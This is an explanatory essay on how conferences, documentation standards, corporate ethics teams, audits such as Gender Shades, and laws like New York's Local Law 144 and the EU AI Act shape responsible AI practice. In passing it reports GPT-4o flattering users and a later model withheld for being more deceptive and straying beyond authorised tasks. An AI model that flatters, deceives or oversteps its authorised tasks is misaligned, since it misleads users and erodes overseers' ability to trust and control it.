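The track's new scope could have a larger effect on what researchers work on. NeurIPS (2026) invites audits, negative results and critical analyses of existing tests, and states that a submission does not have to outperform earlier work. Researchers who do this kind of work can now earn a NeurIPS publication, which matters more to a career than a well-written impact statement. Submissions to the older version of the track rose from 447 in 2022 to 1,820 in 2024, while those to the main track grew by half. Many of these papers presented ordinary training data or new leaderboards, and some authors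 would have done the same work anyway. Still, given this growth, researchers seem to respond quickly when a conference starts rewarding a type of work.

### Datasheets and model cards

When they designed the checklist, Beygelzimer and colleagues drew partly on two older documentation standards, datasheets and model cards. Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet describing its properties and recommended use. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. They also explain which uses they recommend or warn against, how others can obtain the data and who will maintain it.

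A model card does the same job for a trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at FAT* in 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short document giving a model's intended uses, its training and test data, ethical concerns and known limitations. The most important part is a set of test results for separate groups of people, because an overall score would hide differences between them. Their sample card for a smile detector showed that when the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

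Model cards have spread widely, mainly because Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, displays them on models' pages. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those that did accounted for about nine-tenths of downloads. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. Only about one card in six had a section on limitations, and about one in fifty had anything on environmental impact.

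Documentation of datasets is similarly uneven. Xinyu Yang and colleagues analysed 7,433 dataset cards on the same site, also in 2024. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Dataset creators wrote most about the data's contents and structure, and least about what users should be careful of.

Developers thus follow the format but often leave out the parts that Gebru and Mitchell cared about most, much as happened with the impact statements. A description of the training method helps people use a model, so its developer gains from writing one, whereas a list of failures may put users off. Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads increased moderately afterwards. Good documentation may therefore be in a developer's interest, though more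 downloads don't show that anyone used the models more carefully.

Karen Boyd tested whether documentation changes how people think by giving 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asking them to think aloud while using it to solve a task. The eleven who also received a datasheet opened it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. The experiment was small, and engineers may be more attentive with a researcher listening. But it suggests that a complete datasheet can influence a project while there is still time to change it, which a statement in a finished paper cannot do.

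The companies with the most widely used models have been less consistent about documentation. Several now publish "system cards", which developed from model cards but are much longer and cover safety tests. But Google, where most of the people who proposed model cards worked, made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and did not publish its model card until weeks later.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compare such companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on users. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. Part of the fall comes from tougher questions and a different set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing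 power they used and what happened after people started using their models.

The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score well and still build something harmful. The leading developers of advanced models tended to score in the middle. The index's compilers suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little to gain from a high one. Conference organisers can refuse to publish a dataset if its creators leave a documentation field blank, but they have no such power over a company that sells its model directly to the public.

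## Can ethics researchers inside companies change what companies build?

A company's own ethics researchers can get access to a product much earlier than any conference reviewer. They can often look at the training data, talk to the engineers and run tests months before release. But the company they are criticising pays their salaries, and somebody else usually decides what it sells.

### What an ethics team can do

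Many ethics teams mainly give advice. An engineer worried about a model can ask for help and is free to ignore the answer, and some managers never ask. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. The director said ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

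An ethics team may test products, for instance by checking whether a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with some accents. Some companies have a formal review, in which engineers must show their plans to the ethics team before launch. The reviewers can ask for changes, but they may need a senior manager's support to get them. Reviewers with a veto could stop a release even if the managers in charge wanted to go ahead.

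Companies seem rarely to let anyone veto an AI system on ethical grounds. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They found few internal review boards, and those that existed often had no clear authority. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked people at a workshop what would help. Several groups proposed giving employees, oversight committees and board members a veto that nobody could overrule, because the right answer is sometimes not to build the system.

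Workers without such power can raise a concern in the proper way and still change nothing. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes Francine, who worked for a business-software company in 2018. She learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families, and she and a colleague drafted a letter objecting to working for it. A senior executive replied, in effect, that they should do their jobs. Management then hired an outside contractor to help the client.

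### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

The best-known conflict of this kind began over a research paper. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the company's technology and published its findings. They wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender and others while Google was building large language models and already using them in its search engine.

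Google reviews its employees' papers before they are submitted. According to a group of Google employees quoted by Information Age, this process at first approved the paper. In November, however, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why. She offered to remove her name if Google explained the decision and agreed to a clearer review process, and said that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women, criticising Google's diversity programmes and suggesting that colleagues stop working on them. On 2 December a manager wrote that Google accepted her resignation and was making it effective immediately because of the tone of that email.

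Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, defended the company in an email to staff. He said that the authors had allowed only a day for a review that should take two weeks, and that they had left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. In Dean's account, Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google could not meet them and respected her decision to resign. Gebru replied that she had not resigned and told reporters that Google had fired her in retaliation for her email, as VentureBeat reported. Members of her team accused managers of using the review process against her, and said that Google often didn't enforce the two-week rule.

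Some of Dean's scientific criticism was fair, since the paper's most striking figure for carbon emissions later turned out to be far too high. But authors can add missing references quickly, and peer reviewers often ask them to. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, so its faults hardly explain an order to withdraw it. HOLO's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* quotes a Google employee who told the journalist Tom Simonite that resistance to research grew as it came closer to search and advertising, the oldest and most powerful parts of the company. This is one anonymous person's opinion, but it fits what happened. As for whether Gebru resigned, she had said that she might leave, but Google chose the date.

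Within two days, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff, but not for the decision. Mitchell used a program to search her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and sex discrimination and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts may be true. Many companies would dismiss someone for copying confidential files, but Mitchell might not have looked for evidence if she had trusted Google to investigate itself.

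The paper appeared at FAccT that March with four names on it, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to an accompanying note, it had seven authors, but an employer had made some of them remove their names. The dispute made the paper famous. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) reported that internet searches for "large language models" rose sharply the week after Gebru left. Google still built larger models, which Gebru and Mitchell had never had the authority to prevent, and the two had less independence than they thought even over what they published.

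### Deadlines, metrics and persuasion

Most ethics workers never have such a public fight. Three groups of researchers interviewed them about their ordinary work. The first was Metcalf, Moss and boyd, in *Owning Ethics* (2019).

| Study | People interviewed | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Mostly team leaders, at companies with over 1,000 employees and offices in California |
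| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | People with responsible AI projects at 19 organisations, 21 of them in the United States |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mainly present and former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms |

Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that most of their coworkers were friendly and wanted to help. Their main problem was the launch date, which executives set partly to impress investors. Product managers control a project's time and money. Engineers often came to the ethics team after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. Suggestions were much more likely to succeed if the ethics team saw the product while it was still an idea.

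The second obstacle was that companies reward what they can measure. A product team can report more clicks, users or revenue, but it is hard to count the people a product did not harm. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said the lack of suitable metrics was one of their biggest difficulties, and some thought misleading metrics were worse than none. An intern told Ali and colleagues about having to prove that a harmful feature would lose the company more money than restricting it would. The intern never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who tried a fairness toolkit wanted to know whether 80% or 85% was good enough, and the ethics workers often had no answer.

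Metcalf and colleagues noticed that companies tended to turn ethics into checklists and software tools, which engineers know how to use. They traced this to three common beliefs in Silicon Valley: that talented people can handle any problem, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market rewards the best solutions. They worried that staff would complete a checklist and consider the ethics done. Unskilled users can also misuse such tools. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which many practitioners applied every fairness metric a toolkit offered without understanding what the metrics meant.

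Since they couldn't give orders, ethics workers had to persuade people. One told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another found out in advance who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person was in the room. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues spoke to would ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" One person told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it.

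This way of working depends heavily on individuals. Of the 26 people in Rakova's study, 14 worked on their projects alone and 11 did so in their spare time. Frequent reorganisations broke up the friendships they relied on, and the intern in Ali's study had three bosses in three months. Speaking up was also risky. One man quit because he expected to become a whistle-blower without protection. Several people thought the risk was greater for women and minorities, and cited Gebru as proof.

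The three studies agree closely, but their samples are small, and the researchers found many participants through personal contacts. Ali's team approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements. None of the researchers could check what happened to the products. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so an ethics team's greatest successes may never become public. Still, people speaking anonymously about their own work had good reason to mention such successes, but they mostly talked about being overruled or ignored.

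### The cuts, and what remains

Several companies reduced or broke up their teams soon afterwards. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and within days laid off nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team, along with about half the company. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording from the previous October in which an executive told the team that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI.

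These changes did not end responsible AI work at the companies, except perhaps at Twitter. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. In 2024, Microsoft counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. Meta said its staff would continue the same work in their new teams. They may have more influence there because they are closer to the engineers, but they report to managers whom the company judges by their products.

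Deng and colleagues review how companies' responsible AI practices have changed. In studies from before 2022, companies often tested for bias only after a scandal, or because one employee cared about it. Since 2023, researchers have found many more companies with specialised staff, regular fairness tests and committees that review products. Some employees' performance targets now include documenting how a model behaves. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, including FAT/ML's co-founder Solon Barocas, so at least one company still pays for critical research on its own industry.

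But Deng and colleagues also report that more than 120 of the 161 studies describe responsible AI as a lower priority than other AI development. Studies as recent as 2025 describe small teams and too little time. Almost all of this research relies on what people said in interviews, surveys and workshops, and only two of the papers included a controlled experiment. We therefore know that companies have more ethics procedures than they used to, but we know much less about whether these procedures improve their products.

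The companies that build the most advanced models have also developed a different kind of internal control. Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024 and Meta in 2025 published frameworks for testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further, describing one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. It also requires a "safety case", a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. AI safety researchers do most of this work, which deals mainly with what very capable models might do rather than with whether models treat people fairly. Deng and colleagues say that researchers have barely studied how these laboratories make such decisions.

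### What companies publish

Published research is another sign of how much companies care about responsible AI. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), Nur Ahmed and colleagues looked at 519 companies that had published AI research between 2010 and 2022. Only 34.5% had published anything on responsible AI. Even leading AI companies published much less of it than of ordinary AI research, although IBM, Google and Microsoft published more than most. An analysis of 32 million patent citations also found that company patents seldom cited responsible AI papers.

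A company can test its products carefully without publishing anything, so these figures don't show that most companies did no ethics work. The patent result is stronger evidence, because a company that used this research in its inventions would probably have cited some of it. But much useful ethics work, such as removing a feature or rewriting a policy, would never lead to a patent.

If safety research counts too, companies do invest in studying their models' faults, especially faults that would also make the models less useful to customers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six leading American universities. Other researchers had cited the safety and reliability papers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than those of any of the universities. The companies concentrated on testing models and making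 them follow instructions before release, while their attention to problems such as bias in products already in use had declined.

### When a product changed

Twitter made one of the clearest changes in response to internal research. In September 2020, users noticed that when the site automatically cropped a photo to fit the screen, it often seemed to keep a white face and cut out a Black one. Twitter's researchers tested the cropping program on images that each combined photos of different people. The program departed from equal treatment by 8% in favour of women over men and by 4% in favour of white people over Black people. The researchers also argued that even a program that treated groups equally would take away people's choice of how to present themselves. In May 2021, Twitter began to show photos of standard shapes in full on its phone app. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the researchers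 in Rakova's study, led the ethics team by then and publicly explained the decision.

It was easier for Twitter to drop automatic cropping because users had already complained in public, the researchers had measured the problem, and the solution cost little. Nobody paid Twitter for cropping, and many users preferred to see the whole picture. The measurements alone would not have decided the outcome, since Twitter could just as well have responded to a 4% gap by slightly improving the cropping program.

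Microsoft's changes in June 2022 depended more on authority. Its Office of Responsible AI had introduced a company-wide standard, and after a review Microsoft stopped selling new customers software that guessed people's emotions, sex or age from their faces. Existing customers had a year to stop using it. Microsoft said experts disagreed about what emotions are and whether faces reliably reveal them. The company gave up a product, but probably not a very important one, and it is easier to abandon a tool that may not work.

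OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what a company can gain from agreeing on a standard in advance. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it and the usual measurements looked good. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with whatever they say. It released the update, then withdrew it within days after users complained that the model praised even terrible ideas. The company admitted that it should have listened to the testers and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the problem was hard to measure and the other results were good.

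In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after internal tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what its developers and users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

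This is much stronger evidence than published principles, because OpenAI gave up a planned product in a very competitive market. The testers had a standard they could cite, and someone with enough authority enforced it. Outsiders don't know whether the safety staff could have stopped the release if OpenAI's other leaders had disagreed. OpenAI also released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision may have delayed it by weeks rather than years.

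### What made the difference

A measurement seems to help most when the company has decided beforehand what result would be unacceptable. The engineers who asked whether 80% was good enough had a reasonable question, and an ethics team that can't answer it will have trouble stopping anything. Even then, the measurement only informs whoever makes the decision. At Microsoft and OpenAI, people with authority over products also backed the decision, support that Gebru and most of the interviewees did not have.

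None of these successes required the company to act clearly against its own long-term interest. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or ignores their instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as ethical reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Products that please the people who pay for them but harm someone else are more difficult cases. GPT-4o's flattery was a mild example, because users in the trial liked it, and OpenAI changed course only after complaints. Ethics teams may have stopped more harmful products in private, but there is little public evidence that they often can when a lot of money is at stake.

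Employees as a group have sometimes had more power than the ethics team. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) compared the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 companies with the companies' job advertisements, publications and patents. They concluded that competition for AI scientists, many of whom care about responsible AI, pushes companies to adopt such principles. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in February 2025.

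## Do public audits and laws change incentives?

Google could drop its promise on weapons because nobody outside the company could hold it to its principles. Outsiders have put pressure on companies mainly by testing their products and publishing the results, and by passing laws. An algorithmic audit is a structured test of a system for harm or bias.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru audited programs that guess from a photo whether a person is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, sold these programs to other developers but published no accuracy figures for this task in their documentation. The existing test sets would have shown little about accuracy on dark-skinned people, since about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin.

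Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where many members are women and average skin colour is near one end of the range or the other. A dermatologist classified the faces on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can look very different.

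| Share of faces each program got wrong, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's program was right 88% of the time overall, but it got more than a third of darker-skinned women wrong, when tossing a coin would have got half of them wrong. A customer who knew only the overall figure would not have known this.

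The difference could have come from photo quality, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included people with both lighter and darker skin. They found the same pattern, and all of the mistakes Microsoft's program made in that group were on portraits of darker-skinned women. They did not attribute the errors to skin colour alone, since the programs may also have had too few examples of certain face shapes or hairstyles to learn from.

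### What the companies did next

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the companies' systems for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested systems from Amazon and a small company called Kairos, neither of which was in the first audit.

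| Darker-skinned women misclassified | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon's and Kairos's systems made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The three companies in the first audit had also become more accurate overall, so they had not helped one group at the expense of another.

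This is some of the best evidence that criticism from responsible AI researchers can change a commercial product. It isn't a controlled experiment, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because of its sales to police, not at random. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and it would be a strange coincidence if all three companies it audited had fixed the same fault within months of its publication for unrelated reasons.

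The audit worked much like a leaderboard. An outsider gave three competitors the same test, and customers could see who had come last. A company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals at the next test. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, by contrast, examined only one product, and the maker could answer with a different statistic. The makers of face-analysis software couldn't easily argue that mistaking a woman for a man was fair. They also knew how to reduce such errors, mainly by collecting more varied photographs, and a more accurate program was easier to sell.

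An audit that works like a benchmark has the same weaknesses as a benchmark. IBM repeated the test on its own version of the dataset and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. The companies had not received the original photographs, but anyone could collect similar ones from parliamentary websites, so part of the improvement may not extend to ordinary pictures.

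### Better software, same police

Amazon rejected the follow-up study's findings. It said that guessing people's sex is a different task from recognising who they are, that the researchers had used an old version of its software, and that it advised police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence. In April 2019, dozens of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the study in an open letter and asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police.

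Amazon was right that the audit didn't measure how often its software would confuse one person with another, but the broader concern was justified. Later that year the American standards institute, NIST, published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. Many wrongly matched photos of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Amazon had not submitted its software to NIST, so this result doesn't settle the argument about Amazon.

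Fixing the fault also caused new problems. To make its software fairer, IBM released about a million images of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people pictured. If police use face recognition mostly in Black neighbourhoods, a more accurate program may only make the surveillance more effective, as some attendees at the 2018 conference feared.

In June 2020 IBM gave up its general face-recognition business, Amazon stopped selling the technology to police for a year and later extended the pause, and Microsoft promised not to sell it to police until Congress passed a law regulating it. Civil rights groups and senators had been citing the *Gender Shades* audit for two years, but the companies acted during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. This suggests that the audit gave campaigners good evidence but could not have produced this result without the protests.

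Police bought face-recognition software from other companies instead. In January 2020, Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed after a program matched his driving-licence photo to a blurred security video. Neither audit had covered the firm that supplied the program. Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face-recognition match. Unlike an audit of error rates, that rule protects people regardless of how accurate the software is.

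### New York makes audits compulsory

Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test and published everything they found. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, leaves much more to employers. Those who use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

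The audit's main figure is the "impact ratio", a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, exactly the threshold in the federal guideline on hiring. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 may keep using the tool, provided it publishes the ratio.

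Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. After the research team checked the results, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Many of the employers may not have used automated hiring software, or may have sent the notices by email. But surveys suggest that such software is common, so 18 audit reports is still very few.

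The law's wording makes it impossible to say how many employers broke it. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule a human's conclusion. Two companies can therefore use identical software and only one will be covered, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The law firm Fisher Phillips has pointed out that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the main role. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. "Null compliance", the phrase in the paper's title, means that outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether an employer has broken the law.

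Employers also had a good reason not to publish a bad result. At the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost about $550,000 a year, and the city was not fining anyone. But a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth much more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This probably explains why only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8.

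Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits, all they could find up to November 2024. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory technology, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the results. In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier figure less than it seems to, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and is included in the 53% if any of them is below 0.8.

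The larger problem was that in 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. If 50 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all were women whom the tool selected, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is very unlikely. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

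Some audits barely reflected real applicants. The law permits "test data" if an employer has too few records, and one auditor used a random-number generator to invent the scores. Employers can also rely on an audit that pools other companies' data, even if it includes little or none of their own. Vendors still advertised the results, and one wrote that its audit had made sure no bias influenced its screening.

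The city did little to correct any of this. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has admitted that it is not an expert in AI or discrimination and that it received no new resources for the job. In December 2025 the state's comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department.

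The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns the law firm's clients that the department now has more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. These changes should help with employers who ignore the law, but inspectors will still have to accept the exemption for employers who really do let managers decide.

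Local Law 144 did change some behaviour. *Null Compliance* reports that one company said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes others that avoided such tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) later ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

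### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act goes much further than New York's law because it bans some uses of AI and puts most of the duties on the companies that make AI systems. Its rules depend on how risky a use is.

| Rules | In force from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Bans on AI for making intimate deepfakes and child abuse images | December 2026 |
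| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 |

Several of the bans cover practices that responsible AI researchers had criticised for years. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet. They also may not use AI to read employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

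Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", they must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies the maximum is billions of euros, so they have far more to lose than an employer in New York.

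The high-risk rules are closest to what fairness researchers asked for. The maker of a hiring tool will have to examine its data for bias, keep records, arrange for human oversight and show that the tool is accurate enough. These rules were due in August 2026, but on 29 May the EU adopted a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them by 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service has since updated.

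ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public-policy scholar Philip Haynes, points out that the amendments that introduced the delay also simplified the duties of smaller organisations and extended the bans to intimate deepfakes and child abuse images. The lawyer Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. Critics who wanted the rules on time would say that applicants rejected by biased software will wait until the end of 2027 for protection that the EU had promised them for 2026.

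The Act also has an exemption like New York's. A maker can decide that its system isn't high-risk if the system does only a narrow task and has no real influence on the decision. But the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and most programs that rank job applicants probably do. Makers of hiring tools will mostly check their own compliance, so the Act's effect on them will depend heavily on how often regulators check their work.

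### The change in Washington

While Europe was delaying its rules, the United States government turned against some of the ideas behind them. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had told federal agencies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Three days later, he issued his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The administration argued that Biden's rules held back American companies and that much work on fairness presented political views as engineering.

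An order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, probably matters more for fairness research, although it isn't mainly about AI. In it, Trump told agencies to stop enforcing "disparate impact" rules as far as they could. Under these rules, which are behind the 80% guideline, a hiring test can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. Trump argued that employers who fear such cases start choosing people by race to even out the results, which is itself unfair to individuals. Civil rights lawyers answer that software has no intentions to uncover, so unequal results are often the only evidence a rejected applicant can get.

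Both sides have reasonable arguments, and the conflict between treating individuals alike and getting similar results for groups is older than AI. The order removed one of the main reasons to act on a bad audit. The EEOC, the federal agency for job discrimination, decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. Applicants can still sue, because Congress had written the disparate-impact rule into employment law. In May 2025 a federal judge let an age discrimination case against Workday, which makes hiring software, go forward on behalf of applicants across the country. The case could lead to liability for the kind of company that New York's law does not cover.

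In July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order mentions a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Vikings, as Google's Gemini had done in February 2024. Google apologised and switched off the feature for a time. Critics objected that the order is not neutral itself, because it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. "Neutrality" also has no agreed measure, which makes it as hard to test as "harmlessness". Under the government's guidance, published in December 2025, agencies mostly ask vendors for documents, including the model cards that responsible AI researchers had designed partly to reveal bias.

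NIST changed its language too. Its 2023 framework for managing AI risks lists fairness among the qualities of a trustworthy system. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to research partners and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead. Some of the researchers feared that nobody would check whether systems treated people worse because of their race or income. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the framework.

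The Trump administration kept some safeguards. Under a White House memo of April 2025, federal agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it and consider its effects on civil rights. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination in particular. The administration said that companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules. Opponents replied that Congress had passed no national rules to replace them.

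### What reaches the laboratory

Most of these measures affect what companies sell, whereas research funding determines which projects university researchers can start. On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's academic computer science, announced that it had ended grants that no longer fitted its priorities, including work on diversity and on misinformation. It said that its programmes should not favour some groups over others and that research on misinformation could be used to restrict free speech. It cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring, many of them for science education. The totals don't show how many were about AI.

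Researchers objected that the projects had passed peer review and that NSF had cancelled them without judging each on its merits. Some at the University of California sued, and in June a judge ordered the government to restore their grants. The White House also wanted to cut NSF's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress kept it close to the previous year's. Someone planning a doctorate on algorithmic fairness would still have had good reason to choose another subject or describe it differently.

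Federal grant cuts probably weaken outside critics more than the firms they study, because a company laboratory that doesn't need the grants can carry on as before. The cuts probably also leave critics more dependent on those firms for money.

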